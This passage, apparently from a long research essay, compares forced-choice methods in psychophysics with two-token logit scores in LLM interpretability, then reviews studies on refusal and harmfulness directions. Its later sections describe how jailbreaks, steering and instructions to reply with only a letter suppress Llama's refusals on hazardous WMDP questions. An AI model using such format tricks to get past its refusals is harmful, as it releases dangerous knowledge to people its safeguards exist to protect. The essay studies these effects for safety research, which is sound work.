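| Cautious | 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 62% |

The cautious listener reports fewer than half as many tones but hears just as well. To recover sensitivity, a researcher converts both "yes" rates to standard deviations on the normal curve and subtracts:

$$d' = z(\text{yes with tone}) - z(\text{yes without tone})$$

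This gives 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 for the neutral listener and −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1 for the cautious one.

Forced choice was meant to avoid the problem altogether. In the two-alternative version, the listener hears two intervals, exactly one of which contains the tone, and says which one. A cautious listener can't refuse to report the tone, because both answers report it. The best strategy is simply to pick the interval with more evidence. The difference in evidence between the tone interval and the other one averages $d'$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, because both intervals vary randomly. The listener is right whenever the difference is positive, so

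$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $x$. A $d'$ of 0 gives 50% correct, a $d'$ of 1 gives 76%, and a $d'$ of 2 gives 92%. One percentage is enough to calculate sensitivity, and no criterion appears in the formula.

This simplicity made the method very popular. According to UNSW's *Alternative designs*, a university teaching page, the vast majority of vision research now uses other designs in place of yes–no questions, most often the two-alternative task.

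### What a correct answer leaves out

Researchers who study consciousness adopted forced choice for the same reason. In experiments on unconscious perception, people had reported seeing nothing but identified hidden letters or digits better than chance. In *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024) describe the psychologist Eriksen's objection that people might say "I saw nothing" only because they had a strict criterion for saying they had seen something. Many researchers then stopped relying on reports and measured awareness by performance on forced-choice tasks.

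That choice has its own problem, because it assumes that people are aware of whatever they can discriminate. Peirce was right 62% of the time when he had no preference. He would count as aware of the difference on a forced-choice measure, though he would have said he wasn't. The two methods measure different things, and researchers have since gone back to using reports, often on a four-point scale from "no experience" to "an absolutely clear image".

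Forced choice can also differ too much from the situation researchers care about. Düvel and Kopiez discuss a study in which 177 people tried to tell recordings of guitar amplifiers from digital simulations. Listeners normally hear only one version of a piece of music, so participants heard one recording at a time and said which kind it was. The two-alternative design would have needed slightly fewer people but tested a comparison listeners seldom make.

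### Preferring the first interval

The formula for two alternatives assumes that the listener has no preference between the intervals. A listener who prefers the first interval can choose "first" too often, although they can't report more tones than there are.

Suppose a listener with a $d'$ of 1 picks the second interval only if its evidence is greater by at least 1. This listener is right 92% of the time when the tone comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The average is 71%, which the formula converts to a $d'$ of about 0.79. Experimenters usually mix the two orders and report only the average, which hides the bias and makes the listener seem less sensitive.

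Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, looked for such biases in 17 earlier experiments from three laboratories and ran a new experiment comparing forced choice with two consecutive yes–no questions, timed identically. They found little evidence that forced choice is unbiased, or that presenting the stimuli in two intervals leaves sensitivity unchanged. In the new experiment, they also rejected the $\sqrt{2}$ advantage that the theory predicts for two intervals over one.

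Interval bias, a preference for one interval, is much the same as Fechner's constant error. Researchers can see it by plotting the two orders separately, but its cause is harder to find. The first stimulus may feel different from the second, or people may be more inclined to give one answer.

### What happens when people are undecided?

Signal detection theory in its usual form doesn't allow for indecision, because the difference in evidence is always either above or below the criterion. Yet experimenters routinely tell people to guess when they can't decide.

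García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, point out a related contradiction. In another common task, people say whether two stimuli are the same or different, and the standard theory assumes that they answer "same" when the difference in evidence is close to zero. So, according to the textbooks, people can perceive equality when asked "same or different?" but never when asked "which is greater?". This is hard to believe, particularly since an experimenter can wait to ask the question until the stimuli have gone.

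Their alternative, the indecision model, has two boundaries instead of one criterion. Imagine that a person sees a short bar on a horizontal line and must say whether it is left or right of the middle. Below the lower boundary $c_1$ the person judges "left", and above the upper boundary $c_2$ the person judges "right". Between them the person is undecided, and guesses "right" with probability $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi). If the evidence has an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of 1, the probability of answering "right" is

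$$P = \Phi(\mu - c_2) + \xi\,[\Phi(c_2 - \mu) - \Phi(c_1 - \mu)]$$

The first term covers real judgements of "right", and the second covers guesses.

If the bar is exactly in the middle ($\mu = 0$) and the boundaries are at −0.5 and 0.5, the person judges "right" on 31% of trials and "left" on 31%, and is undecided on 38%. If the person guesses evenly when undecided ($\xi = 0.5$), they answer "right" half the time. If $\xi$ rises to 0.9, they answer "right" 65% of the time, although their perception hasn't changed. A researcher using the standard theory would conclude that either the perceived position or the criterion had moved by 0.39 standard deviations.

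If people guess evenly when undecided, the 50% point stays in the right place but the curve becomes less steep. With these boundaries, the 75% point moves from 0.67 to 0.76, which raises the apparent threshold by 13%. Fechner's rule has the same effect, because scoring undecided answers as half right is equivalent to guessing evenly.

Some experimental evidence supports the model. In a study by van Eijk and colleagues, people heard a click and saw a flash at slightly different times. Their answers implied a different point of perceived simultaneity when they had to say which came first than when they had to say whether the two were simultaneous. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana reanalysed the data and found that a single description of how each person perceived the timing could fit both tasks, if the boundaries and the guessing could differ between tasks. When forced to name an order, one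 person seems to have answered "flash first" on only a fifth of undecided trials.

Their review also cites experiments in which the instructions for uncertain trials shifted the whole curve. Morgan and colleagues told people to favour "left" or "right" when unsure of a bar's position, and the apparent middle of the line moved far to one side or the other. This is good evidence that answering habits can look like changes in perception, but not for the indecision model in particular. Someone who always says "right" when undecided answers "right" with probability $\Phi(\mu - c_1)$, which is the same formula signal detection theory gives for a person whose only criterion is $c_1$.

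### Adding a third answer

The two theories can be impossible to separate with forced-choice data. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks*, an earlier paper on the indecision model, compared that model with a version of signal detection theory that has an off-centre criterion. The two models fitted the data equally well but gave meaningfully different estimates of what people had perceived.

The paper's solution was to let people say they are undecided, a three-answer format that Fechner had used a century and a half earlier. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's simulations in 2017 showed that this format gave more accurate estimates than either forced choice or the same–different question, and that some hypotheses can't be tested with forced-choice data. The format requires only a third response key and a more complicated analysis.

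The analysis compares the two orders. Suppose people compare a test stimulus with a fixed standard. If the undecided zone is off-centre, it shifts the curve one way when the test comes first and equally far the other way when it comes second. The true point of equality lies midway between the two curves. If the test actually looks larger than the standard, both curves shift in the same direction. The third answer also lets the researcher see the width of the undecided zone directly instead of inferring it from guesses.

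García-Pérez and Peli used this method to study aniseikonia, in which an object looks larger to one eye than to the other. People compared two semicircles, one shown to each eye, and could answer that they were equal. For one participant, the curves moved apart when the semicircles changed sides, but the midpoint was close to the true size. That participant had a strong answering bias and no meaningful difference between the eyes. If a forced-choice test had kept the test semicircle on one side, the researchers could have mistaken the bias for a visual defect.

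The third answer does bring back a criterion, because people differ in how readily they say "equal". In the click-and-flash data, the boundaries of the undecided zone changed with the question asked, even though the perceived timing apparently did not. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana argue that a criterion researchers can estimate does less harm than guesses hidden among the other answers.

### The reply from signal detection theory

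Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, found a way to separate the two kinds of bias without a third answer. People saw a nearly horizontal striped patch and said whether it pointed up or down, relative to a reference point they imagined on the right. On other trials they imagined the reference point on the left, so the same tilt called for the opposite answer, because a patch whose right end points down has a left end that points up.

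Someone who sees every patch as rotated clockwise will press "down" too often in the first case and "up" too often in the second, while someone who just prefers "up" will press it too often in both. Of 32 people, 30 had a significant sensory bias, and 15 of those also had a decisional one. The sensory biases were about three times as large in the main experiment.

Linares and colleagues then compared the two theories on the 19 data sets with a significant decisional bias. Signal detection theory with a shifted criterion fitted better than the full indecision model in 18 of them, and better than a simpler indecision model, with boundaries equally far from zero, in all 19. The comparison penalised each theory for extra parameters, and the full indecision model has two more.

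This result is a real problem for the indecision model, but the test was narrow. People judged one patch at a time, so the result doesn't show which theory is better when people compare two intervals. Linares and colleagues also let the signal detection criterion change sides when the reference did, but kept the indecision boundaries fixed and reversed only the guessing preference. In the indecision model, all the decisional bias therefore had to come from guessing. The model might have done better if its boundaries had also been free to change sides.

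Peirce and Jastrow's results also raise a problem for the model, which assumes that undecided people choose without regard to the evidence. If the two kinds of trial are equally common, those guesses should be right about half the time, but the two men were right on 62% to 70% of the trials they rated 0. The model could still be right if many of those trials involved a faint preference, which is possible because the men gave that rating more often than all the others together. Even so, people can evidently feel that they are guessing when the evidence is influencing their choices.

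### Choosing an emotion from a list

Research on facial expressions raises a different objection, that the right answer may not be among the choices. In classic studies by Ekman and others, people picked an emotion from a short list to describe the face in a photograph. Their agreement supported the idea that people everywhere recognise the same expressions. Russell (1993) examined this method in *Forced-choice response format in the study of facial expression*, and Schiano, Ehrlich and colleagues (2000) describe response format as Russell's primary criticism of the classic research.

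If everyone who sees a face thinks it looks mildly annoyed, but they must choose from happiness, sadness, fear, disgust, surprise and anger, they may all choose anger. The study would then report perfect agreement on a word none of them would have used. Comparing the result with chance doesn't detect this problem, because random guessing can't explain such agreement.

*The forced choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions* (Frank and Stennett, 2001) added the option "none of these terms are correct". People still agreed on the standard expressions more than chance would predict, and adding four more emotion words did not change the pattern. But the artificial agreement on wrong labels disappeared, and people chose "none" when they saw a novel expression. Leaving out this option had therefore mattered most for faces that did not fit the list.

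*The effect of forced choice on facial emotion recognition* goes further and rejects the concern about the method. Its 33 participants recognised the intended emotion in 68% of cases for fear and up to 94% for happiness, well above chance. Those rates alone don't answer Russell, because people choosing the nearest available word would also score well above chance. Frank and Stennett's experiment is more informative because it let people reject the whole list.

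### What the field agrees on

Defenders of both theories agree that how often people choose one of two answers can't, by itself, separate what they perceive from a preference for that answer. In Linares and colleagues' equations, the choice rate with a single reference point depends only on the decisional bias minus the sensory bias, so running more trials can't distinguish between pairs of biases with the same difference. García-Pérez (2014), in *Does time ever fly or slow down?*, reaches the same conclusion for people who judge the duration of one stimulus at a time.

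Both sides therefore change something else in the experiment, such as the meaning of the answers or the order of the stimuli, but no single change reveals everything. Linares and colleagues note that if people say which of two patches is rotated further clockwise, experimenters can't tell from the answers whether they see every patch as rotated clockwise, because that error affects both patches equally and cancels out.

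Researchers also agree that people are sometimes undecided, since even experimenters whose theory rules out indecision tell participants to guess. They disagree about whether the theory needs a separate zone for indecision, and whether allowing a third answer is worth the extra analysis. Some of these problems may not arise for a two-token score, since a researcher calculates it from a language model's logits without asking the model to choose.

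## Which of these faults carry over to a two-token score?

Most of them carry over. The logit difference doesn't change when a third answer becomes more likely. It can change a lot when a model only rewords the same answer, and it can rise because a patch has damaged the model. Guessing is less of a problem than it is with people, because the run that produces the two logits also produces all the other logits.

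The comparison with sensitivity and criterion is the hardest to judge. Language models seem to represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, but that decision may not depend on a threshold for evidence of harm.

### Two ways to force a choice

People in a forced-choice experiment know that they have only two answers. A language model is in the same position when the prompt tells it to answer only "A" or "B", so that the prompt forces the choice. In most circuit work the model may write anything, and it is the measure that forces the choice, because the researcher scores only two tokens. The two kinds of forcing can occur together or separately:

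| | Researcher scores two tokens | Researcher reads the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows two answers | Logit(A) − Logit(B) on a multiple-choice question | Share of "No" answers to a yes-or-no question |
| Prompt allows any answer | Logit(Sorry) − Logit(Sure) after a request | Free generation, judged as text |

A list of permitted answers is part of the model's input, so it changes the logits and may change which components produce them. A score calculated afterwards changes neither, and anyone who saved the logits can calculate a different one later. A circuit is harder to revise because the search used the score to decide which connections to keep, so a researcher would have to repeat the search with the new score.

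### A third answer

The logit difference between tokens $a$ and $b$ equals $\log(p_a/p_b)$. The softmax sum cancels, so no other token's logit affects it. If a patch changes each logit $x_i$ by $\delta_i$, the score changes by $\delta_a - \delta_b$. The score is one of the 49,999 such differences needed to describe the whole distribution over a 50,000-token vocabulary.

Suppose a model can open its answer in only three ways, and a patch raises the logit for hedging from 0 to 6.

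| Opening (invented numbers) | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 4 | 86.7% | 4 | 11.7% |
| Comply | 2 | 11.7% | 2 | 1.6% |
| Hedge | 0 | 1.6% | 6 | 86.7% |

The patch changes the model from refusing nearly every time to hedging nearly every time. The logit difference between refusing and complying is 2 in both cases, so the measured effect is exactly zero, and a search using this score would leave the responsible component out of the circuit. The change would be easy to detect with KL divergence, which is about 1.9 with the unpatched distribution as the reference.

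A two-token score has the same problem as asking people to label an annoyed face from a list of six emotions that doesn't include annoyance. Researchers who study faces dealt with this by adding the option "none of these terms are correct". For a model, the nearest equivalent is the combined probability of the two scored tokens, which falls here from 98% to 13%. The logit difference doesn't include that total, so a researcher has to report it separately.

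A component can make the model less likely both to refuse and to comply without changing the score, if it lowers both logits equally. Similarly, an error that affected both striped patches equally did not change people's answers.

### Buses, trains and apologies

The same cancellation is the basis of a well-known theory of choice. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. In the resulting rule, each option $s$ has a fixed value $v_s$, and the probability of choosing it from a set $A$ is

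$$P(s \text{ from } A) = \frac{v_s}{\sum_{t \in A} v_t}$$

With $e^{x_s}$ as the value of each option, this is the softmax function.

The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that the rule fails when some options are nearly the same. His example used a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony under two different conductors (Blavatskyy, 2024, *Debreu's choice model*). Later writers replaced the music with a train or a car and buses of different colours.

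*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives the example of someone who chooses a bus over a train 60% of the time and doesn't care about the bus's colour. If this person could choose between a train and three buses of different colours, they might still take a bus 60% of the time.

| Options | Luce's rule | Someone indifferent to colour |
|---|---|---|
| One bus, one train | Bus 60%, train 40% | Bus 60%, train 40% |
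| Three buses, one train | Each bus 27%, train 18% | Each bus 20%, train 40% |

Luce's rule keeps the odds of each bus against the train at 60 to 40, so extra buses take passengers from the train. If passengers don't care about colour, extra buses only take passengers from each other. A researcher who watched such a passenger choose from all four options, and compared only the red bus with the train, would see 20% against 40%, and the passenger would appear to prefer trains.

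Any single run of a language model obeys the softmax formula by construction, so Debreu's objection doesn't make softmax wrong here. But it is a mistake to treat one token as representative of every wording with the same meaning. A model learns from text in which people word the same answer in different ways, and it divides the probability among those wordings.

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues describe this problem for language models that answer multiple-choice questions by ranking the probability of each answer. "Computer" and "PC" can mean the same thing but compete for probability, so a correct answer can lose to a wrong one that has fewer synonyms. Splitting doesn't explain every wrong answer, though. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues show this in their reply, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*.

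### When does the wording matter?

Suppose a model opens its refusals with "I", "Sorry" or "As" (for "As an AI"), and opens its compliant answers with "Sure". A patch moves 0.25 of the probability from "I" to "Sorry".

| Opening (invented numbers) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| "Sorry" | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| "As" | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Sure" | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Total refusal** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
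| **"I" minus "Sure"** | +0.41 | −1.39 |
| **"Sorry" minus "Sure"** | +0.41 | +1.01 |

The model refuses exactly as often after the patch as before. But someone who scored "I" against "Sure" would conclude that the patch had turned a refusal into compliance, and someone who scored "Sorry" against "Sure" would conclude that it had strengthened the refusal.

It helps to separate the two things that the score combines. Let $R$ be the total probability of refusing and $C$ the total probability of complying. Let $s_a$ be the share of refusals that open with token $a$, and $s_b$ the share of compliant answers that open with token $b$. Then

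$$x_a - x_b = \log\frac{R}{C} + \log s_a - \log s_b$$

The first term is what a researcher wants to know, and the other two describe only the wording. If the shares are the same in every run, they add the same constant to every score, and this constant cancels because a patching effect depends only on differences between runs. Splitting an answer among several words therefore distorts the effect only when a patch or a change of prompt alters the split.

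This may be why Logit(Sorry) − Logit(Sure) led to useful heads in Llama 2 even though the model's refusals usually began with "I". As long as "Sorry" accounts for a steady share of refusals, even a small one, it rises and falls with the total. But the share need not be steady. The clean and corrupted prompts in that experiment asked about different things, such as bombs and pies, and a model might well apologise more often when refusing one than the other.

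A constant share can still distort recovery when researchers calculate it without a corrupted baseline. Suppose the full model's value of $\log(R/C)$ is 1.39 and the circuit's is 1.09, a recovery of 78%. If "I" opens 37.5% of refusals in both, and "Sure" opens every compliant answer, each two-token score is 0.98 lower than $\log(R/C)$. The scores are then 0.41 and 0.11, and the recovery falls to 27%.

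Adding up all the refusal openings avoids the problem only if we know which openings are refusals. Gul and colleagues define two options as duplicates if swapping one for the other leaves the probabilities of all remaining options unchanged. This depends on the person choosing, so we can't identify duplicates by inspecting the options alone. A red bus and a yellow bus aren't duplicates for someone who cares about colour. Similarly, whether "I" belongs with "Sorry" depends on what the model writes next, which could be "I cannot help with that" or "I'd be glad to".

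### Damage that looks like recovery

The third example starts from a clean run with a difference of +3 and a corrupted run with −3 (also invented). A patch halves all the logits in the corrupted run. This makes the distribution flatter but leaves the tokens in the same order, so the model still prefers the wrong answer. The difference is now −1.5, and the measured effect is

$$\frac{-1.5 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = 25\%$$

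The patch hasn't supplied any information about the right answer, but the component appears to restore a quarter of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this fault and compare five types of score. They mark only the logit difference as definitely prone to it, a single logit as "maybe" prone, and log probability, probability and accuracy-type scores as not prone. But those last three can't distinguish a preference for "Mary" over "John" from a general tendency to write a name, so none of the five is clearly free of both problems.

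In the extreme case, a patch makes every token equally likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each has a probability of 0.002%, and the model writes gibberish. The logit difference is then 0, which counts as 50% recovery.

Zero on the patching scale is the corrupted run, in which the model confidently prefers the wrong answer, so a model with no preference scores above zero and appears to have made progress. Psychophysicists would avoid this mistake because they know that a person who presses keys at random is right half the time, and they treat that result as zero sensitivity.

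The result can be worse if the corrupted run's logit difference is further from zero than the clean run's. With a clean difference of +1 and a corrupted difference of −9, destroying the output moves the difference to about zero, which counts as 90% recovery. A "circuit" that produced only noise would therefore pass the 85% threshold for faithfulness. A researcher can catch this by checking whether the probability of the right answer has gone up.

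The same damage can mislead in the other direction. If a researcher puts corrupted activations into a clean run and this only makes the output flatter, the logit difference falls from +3 towards 0. The component then seems necessary for that particular behaviour, when it may be necessary for producing any sensible text.

### Do models guess?

An undecided person who presses "left" leaves the same record as a person who saw the bar on the left. The indecision model is meant to estimate, from many trials, how often that happened. With a language model, we often don't need to infer this. A logit difference of 0 could mean that the two tokens have 45% each, or that they have 0.001% each and the model was about to write something else. We can tell which from the probabilities of all the tokens, without asking the model another question.

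This advantage has limits. If the prompt allows only two answers, a model with no preference will probably still divide its probability between them. A split of 60% to 40% might then reflect a weak judgement or just a habit of favouring one word, and the distribution doesn't show which. The distribution also covers only the next token. A model that gives "I" a 95% probability looks decided, but it may be about equally likely to go on to refuse or help.

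The source of randomness also differs. In signal detection theory, a listener answers "yes" on 70% of trials because the evidence varies from trial to trial. A model given the same prompt computes essentially the same logits each time, and any variation in its answer comes from sampling a token.

These two processes are hard to distinguish using choices alone. *Revisiting the connection between the Luce's choice rule and signal detection theory*, which focuses on memory tasks, uses simulations and proofs to show that the softmax and signal detection rules can produce very similar choices. However, the softmax parameter changed with the structure of the task even when the stimuli stayed the same. If something similar applies to language models, a logit difference of 2 may not mean the same in a two-option question as in open text.

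Interval bias carries over more directly, since a model may be biased towards the letter "A" whichever answer it labels. Swapping the labels separates this bias from the preference for refusing, much as comparing the two presentation orders does in psychophysics. Suppose that Logit(A) − Logit(B) is +2.5 when "A" means refusing and +0.5 when "A" means complying. If the two effects simply add, the letter bias is half the sum of these values, or 1.5, and the preference for refusing is half their difference, or 1.0. A researcher who used only the first labelling would overestimate the preference for refusing by a factor of 2.5.

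When the prompt is open-ended, a model may similarly favour certain opening words. If it favours them to the same degree in every run, this preference is another constant that cancels out of a patching effect.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A refusal score can fall for two reasons. The model may no longer detect that a request is harmful, which looks like a loss of sensitivity, or it may detect the harm and comply anyway, which looks like a stricter criterion for refusing.

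Results on harmful requests alone can't separate these. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of someone who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes" to every one. This person scores 100%, but so would a person with amnesia who says "yes" to everything, so the test also needs new faces.

Even when a test includes both harmful and harmless requests, the share handled correctly can mislead, as it did for the neutral and cautious listeners. In another of Wixted's examples, applied here to models, a model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones is right 84% of the time on average. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones is right only 74% of the time, although $d'$ is about 2 for both.

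Patching experiments use both harmful and harmless requests, but each patched run starts from only one kind. In the Llama 2 experiment, patching six heads could make the model refuse to explain how to make a pie. Either the patch made the model treat the request as dangerous, or it made the model more likely to refuse any request.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for representations of harmfulness and refusal inside the model. They compared its internal state at the last token of the user's instruction with its state at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests without those markers, which suggested that refusal might form at those tokens.

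When the model mistakenly accepted a harmful request, its state at the end of the instruction was more like its states for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt its state was more like those for harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model mistakenly refused showed the opposite pattern. Zhao and colleagues therefore concluded that the state at the end of the instruction encodes harmfulness and the state at the end of the prompt encodes refusal.

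The difference between group averages at each position gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles. But adding either direction to a harmless request's internal state made the models refuse it, so a refusal score alone would not have distinguished the two directions.

### One word with two meanings

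To separate the directions, Zhao and colleagues added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, it normally answered "No", but adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". This is good evidence that the direction doesn't simply cause refusals, because a push towards refusing should have favoured "No".

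The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Adding it generally left the answers about harmless requests at "No", which Zhao and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model still judged the requests harmless. But "No" is also a natural way to refuse. In their example of a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". If that "No" expressed the model's judgment of harm, the model would now consider bomb-making harmless. It is more likely, as they also conclude, that the direction directly promotes words of refusal. The model might then have answered "No" about the harmless requests whether or not it judged them harmful.

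A reader raised a related question in the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong forum post about the paper. The reply confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test was the share of "No" answers. It predicted that without the instruction to choose one of two words, the steered model would sometimes answer something like "No" and sometimes ignore the question and decline to help. The instruction had therefore made the model express both an answer and a refusal as "No".

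Other results also support separate representations of harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) weakened the refusal signal but left a strong harmfulness signal. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also changed the harmfulness signal very little. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from that signal, and on Qwen2 it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

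### How far does the parallel go?

In signal detection theory, a cautious listener needs more of the same evidence before saying "yes". In Llama 2, the refusal direction is nearly at right angles to the harmfulness direction, and adding the refusal direction seems to produce refusal words directly. This may be closer to triggering the refusal itself than to lowering the level of harm at which the model refuses.

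One could test this by writing requests that become more harmful in small steps, then checking whether the refusal direction shifts the point at which the model starts to refuse. Comparing clearly harmful requests with clearly harmless ones can't show such a shift. There may not be a single scale of evidence, since Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did.

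*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) treats refusal as a threshold. It finds that models sometimes comply with harmful requests in other languages even though their internal states still distinguish those requests from harmless ones. However, it uses a fixed threshold instead of estimating one from the models' choices.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) finds a refusal direction by the common method of subtracting the average state for 450 harmless prompts from the average for 450 harmful ones. A chat model usually refuses the harmful prompts and accepts the harmless ones, so the difference may contain recognition of harm as well as refusal. Measuring at the last token probably reduces how much the two are mixed, if Zhao and colleagues are right about what that position encodes.

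The relationship between the two directions isn't fixed either. *HARC* (2026) also reports that they are separable, and introduces a fine-tuning method that couples them to make jailbreaks less likely to succeed. In a model trained this way, a drop in the refusal score would be better evidence that the model had failed to recognise the harm than in a model where the two directions can vary separately.

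## Does telling a model to pick a letter change the mechanism being studied?

Telling a model to pick a letter changes the mechanism in at least one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. It almost always gives a letter when the prompt asks for one, even on dangerous questions that it usually refuses when they are open-ended. The letter prompt also moves its internal state much less in the direction associated with refusal. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, refusal features stay active when the model has to choose between two options, and they lead it to choose wrong answers.

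Both results concern prompts that force the model to choose. They don't show that scoring two tokens after an open prompt is a problem, since calculating a score afterwards doesn't change the model's computation. They matter for circuit research because asking for a letter is an easy way to get a clean pair of tokens to compare.

### The same questions with and without options

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used the 3,668 four-option questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To make open-ended versions, they removed the options and reworded the 23% of questions that depended on them.

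Llama-3.1-8B was asked each open question ten times and Qwen3-8B eight times. Based on a search for refusal phrases, Llama refused in about 10% of its answers and Qwen in 1.3%. The multiple-choice prompt told the models to reply with only a letter, and a refusal was counted whenever the most likely next token was anything else. This almost never happened, even on questions that Llama had refused in at least six of its ten open attempts.

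These two definitions of refusal exaggerate the contrast. A model with a 30% chance of refusing would refuse some of its open attempts, but its most likely token could still be a letter every time. The exaggeration is probably small, because the probability of refusal under the multiple-choice prompt was also close to zero.

The models were about as accurate on questions they tended to refuse as on questions they never refused. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that a WMDP score measures a model's knowledge but is weak evidence of whether the model would refuse to share it. The benchmark is meant to measure knowledge, so this is a problem only for people who treat the score as evidence of safe behaviour.

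### Letters form abruptly and refusals gradually

Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, which converts the internal state at any layer into a prediction of the next token, to see when each kind of answer forms. They tracked refusal in Llama with a single token, "I", which began 99.5% of refusals and only 1.7% of other open answers. Because refusals were rare, about 13% of the open answers that began with "I" were still not refusals. For Qwen, they tracked refusal with "I" and "As".

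| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter becomes likely (multiple choice) | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
| Refusal token builds up (open question) | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |

The letter's probability rose in the same way whether or not the model tended to refuse the open version. The refusal token's probability stayed near zero throughout.

They also measured how closely the internal state pointed in a refusal direction. They calculated this direction in the usual way, as a difference between group averages, from another set of prompts that the model had refused or accepted. The cosine similarities at layer 11 of Llama were:

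| Prompt | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| Open questions that Llama mostly refused | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions as multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Benign reference prompts | 0.03 |

Epifantsev and colleagues describe this as a threefold reduction. The reduction is even larger when measured relative to the benign prompts, because the multiple-choice versions are almost at the benign level. It is probably the study's best evidence that the prompt changes the computation as well as the output, since it doesn't depend on which word the model writes first.

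The evidence from Qwen is much weaker. The model's cosines were close to zero in both formats, and there were only 40 refused questions that it answered correctly as multiple choice and 27 that it got wrong. Epifantsev and colleagues call the Qwen result suggestive.

Even in Llama, it's not clear which step the prompt affects. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and this study measured only refusal. Llama might still represent a question as harmful and answer anyway, or the letter format might weaken that representation. Measuring the harmfulness direction in both formats would help distinguish these possibilities.

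### The instruction matters more than the options

A multiple-choice prompt differs from an open one in several ways, so Epifantsev and colleagues tested its parts separately. They used 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice.

| Prompt contains | Probability of the refusal token |
|---|---|
| Question and four options | About 0.5 |
| The same, plus a sentence saying that it is multiple choice | 0.34–0.52 |
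| The same, plus an instruction to reply with only a letter | About 0.05 |

With the last instruction, the correct letter's probability rose to about 0.75. Three wordings of the instruction had similar effects, and moving it between the system prompt and the user's message made no detectable difference. Qwen, too, committed to a letter only when told to reply with one.

So offering Llama four answers was not enough to stop it refusing. Ruling out every other reply made the difference, much as it had in Frank and Stennett's experiment on facial expressions. A researcher who wants to study refusal could keep the options and drop the instruction to pick a letter, but the first token might then not be a letter.

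Some of the fall from 0.5 to 0.05 may not reflect a change in refusal. Telling the model to answer with only a letter makes it unlikely to start any reply with "I", including "I think the answer is B". Epifantsev and colleagues checked that "I" signals refusal in open answers, but not in answers to prompts that list options.

### Does choosing a letter suppress refusal?

Epifantsev and colleagues argue that the process that selects a letter competes with refusal. To test this, they ranked Llama's attention heads by how much each added to the logits of the four letters, then disabled the top ten. The correct letter's probability fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the refusal token's rose from about 0.008 to 0.05. Disabling randomly chosen heads from the same layers changed little.

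This effect is small, since the model would still begin with "I" only one time in 20. The effect did not appear in Qwen, or in Llama when the system prompt required it to pick a letter.

Much of the rise also has a simpler explanation. The researchers chose heads that raise the logits of all four letters, so disabling those heads should lower all four and give every other token a larger share of the probability. If the four letters start with 99% between them and their logits all fall by 2 while the other logits stay the same, the other tokens' combined share rises from 1% to about 7%.

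| Token (illustrative numbers) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | 77% | 72% |
| Three wrong letters | 22% | 21% |
| "I" | 0.75% | 5.2% |
| Everything else | 0.25% | 1.7% |

The probability of "I" rises sevenfold, although nothing has strengthened the refusal signal. Random heads wouldn't have this effect, because most contribute little to the letters. The correct letter fell further in the experiment than in this example, so something else must have changed. The raw logit of "I" would show whether any of the refusal signal had come back.

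Competition from these heads is also an unlikely cause, because they are in layers 24 to 31 and later layers can't affect earlier ones within a single prediction. The correct letter is already likely by layer 18, and the refusal direction already differs between the two formats at layer 11. The instruction probably stops refusal from forming well before these heads contribute to the letter.

### Refusal that appears as a wrong answer

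*Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku can remain active in a multiple-choice question. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two options each, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, Haiku answered only 62 correctly (48.1%).

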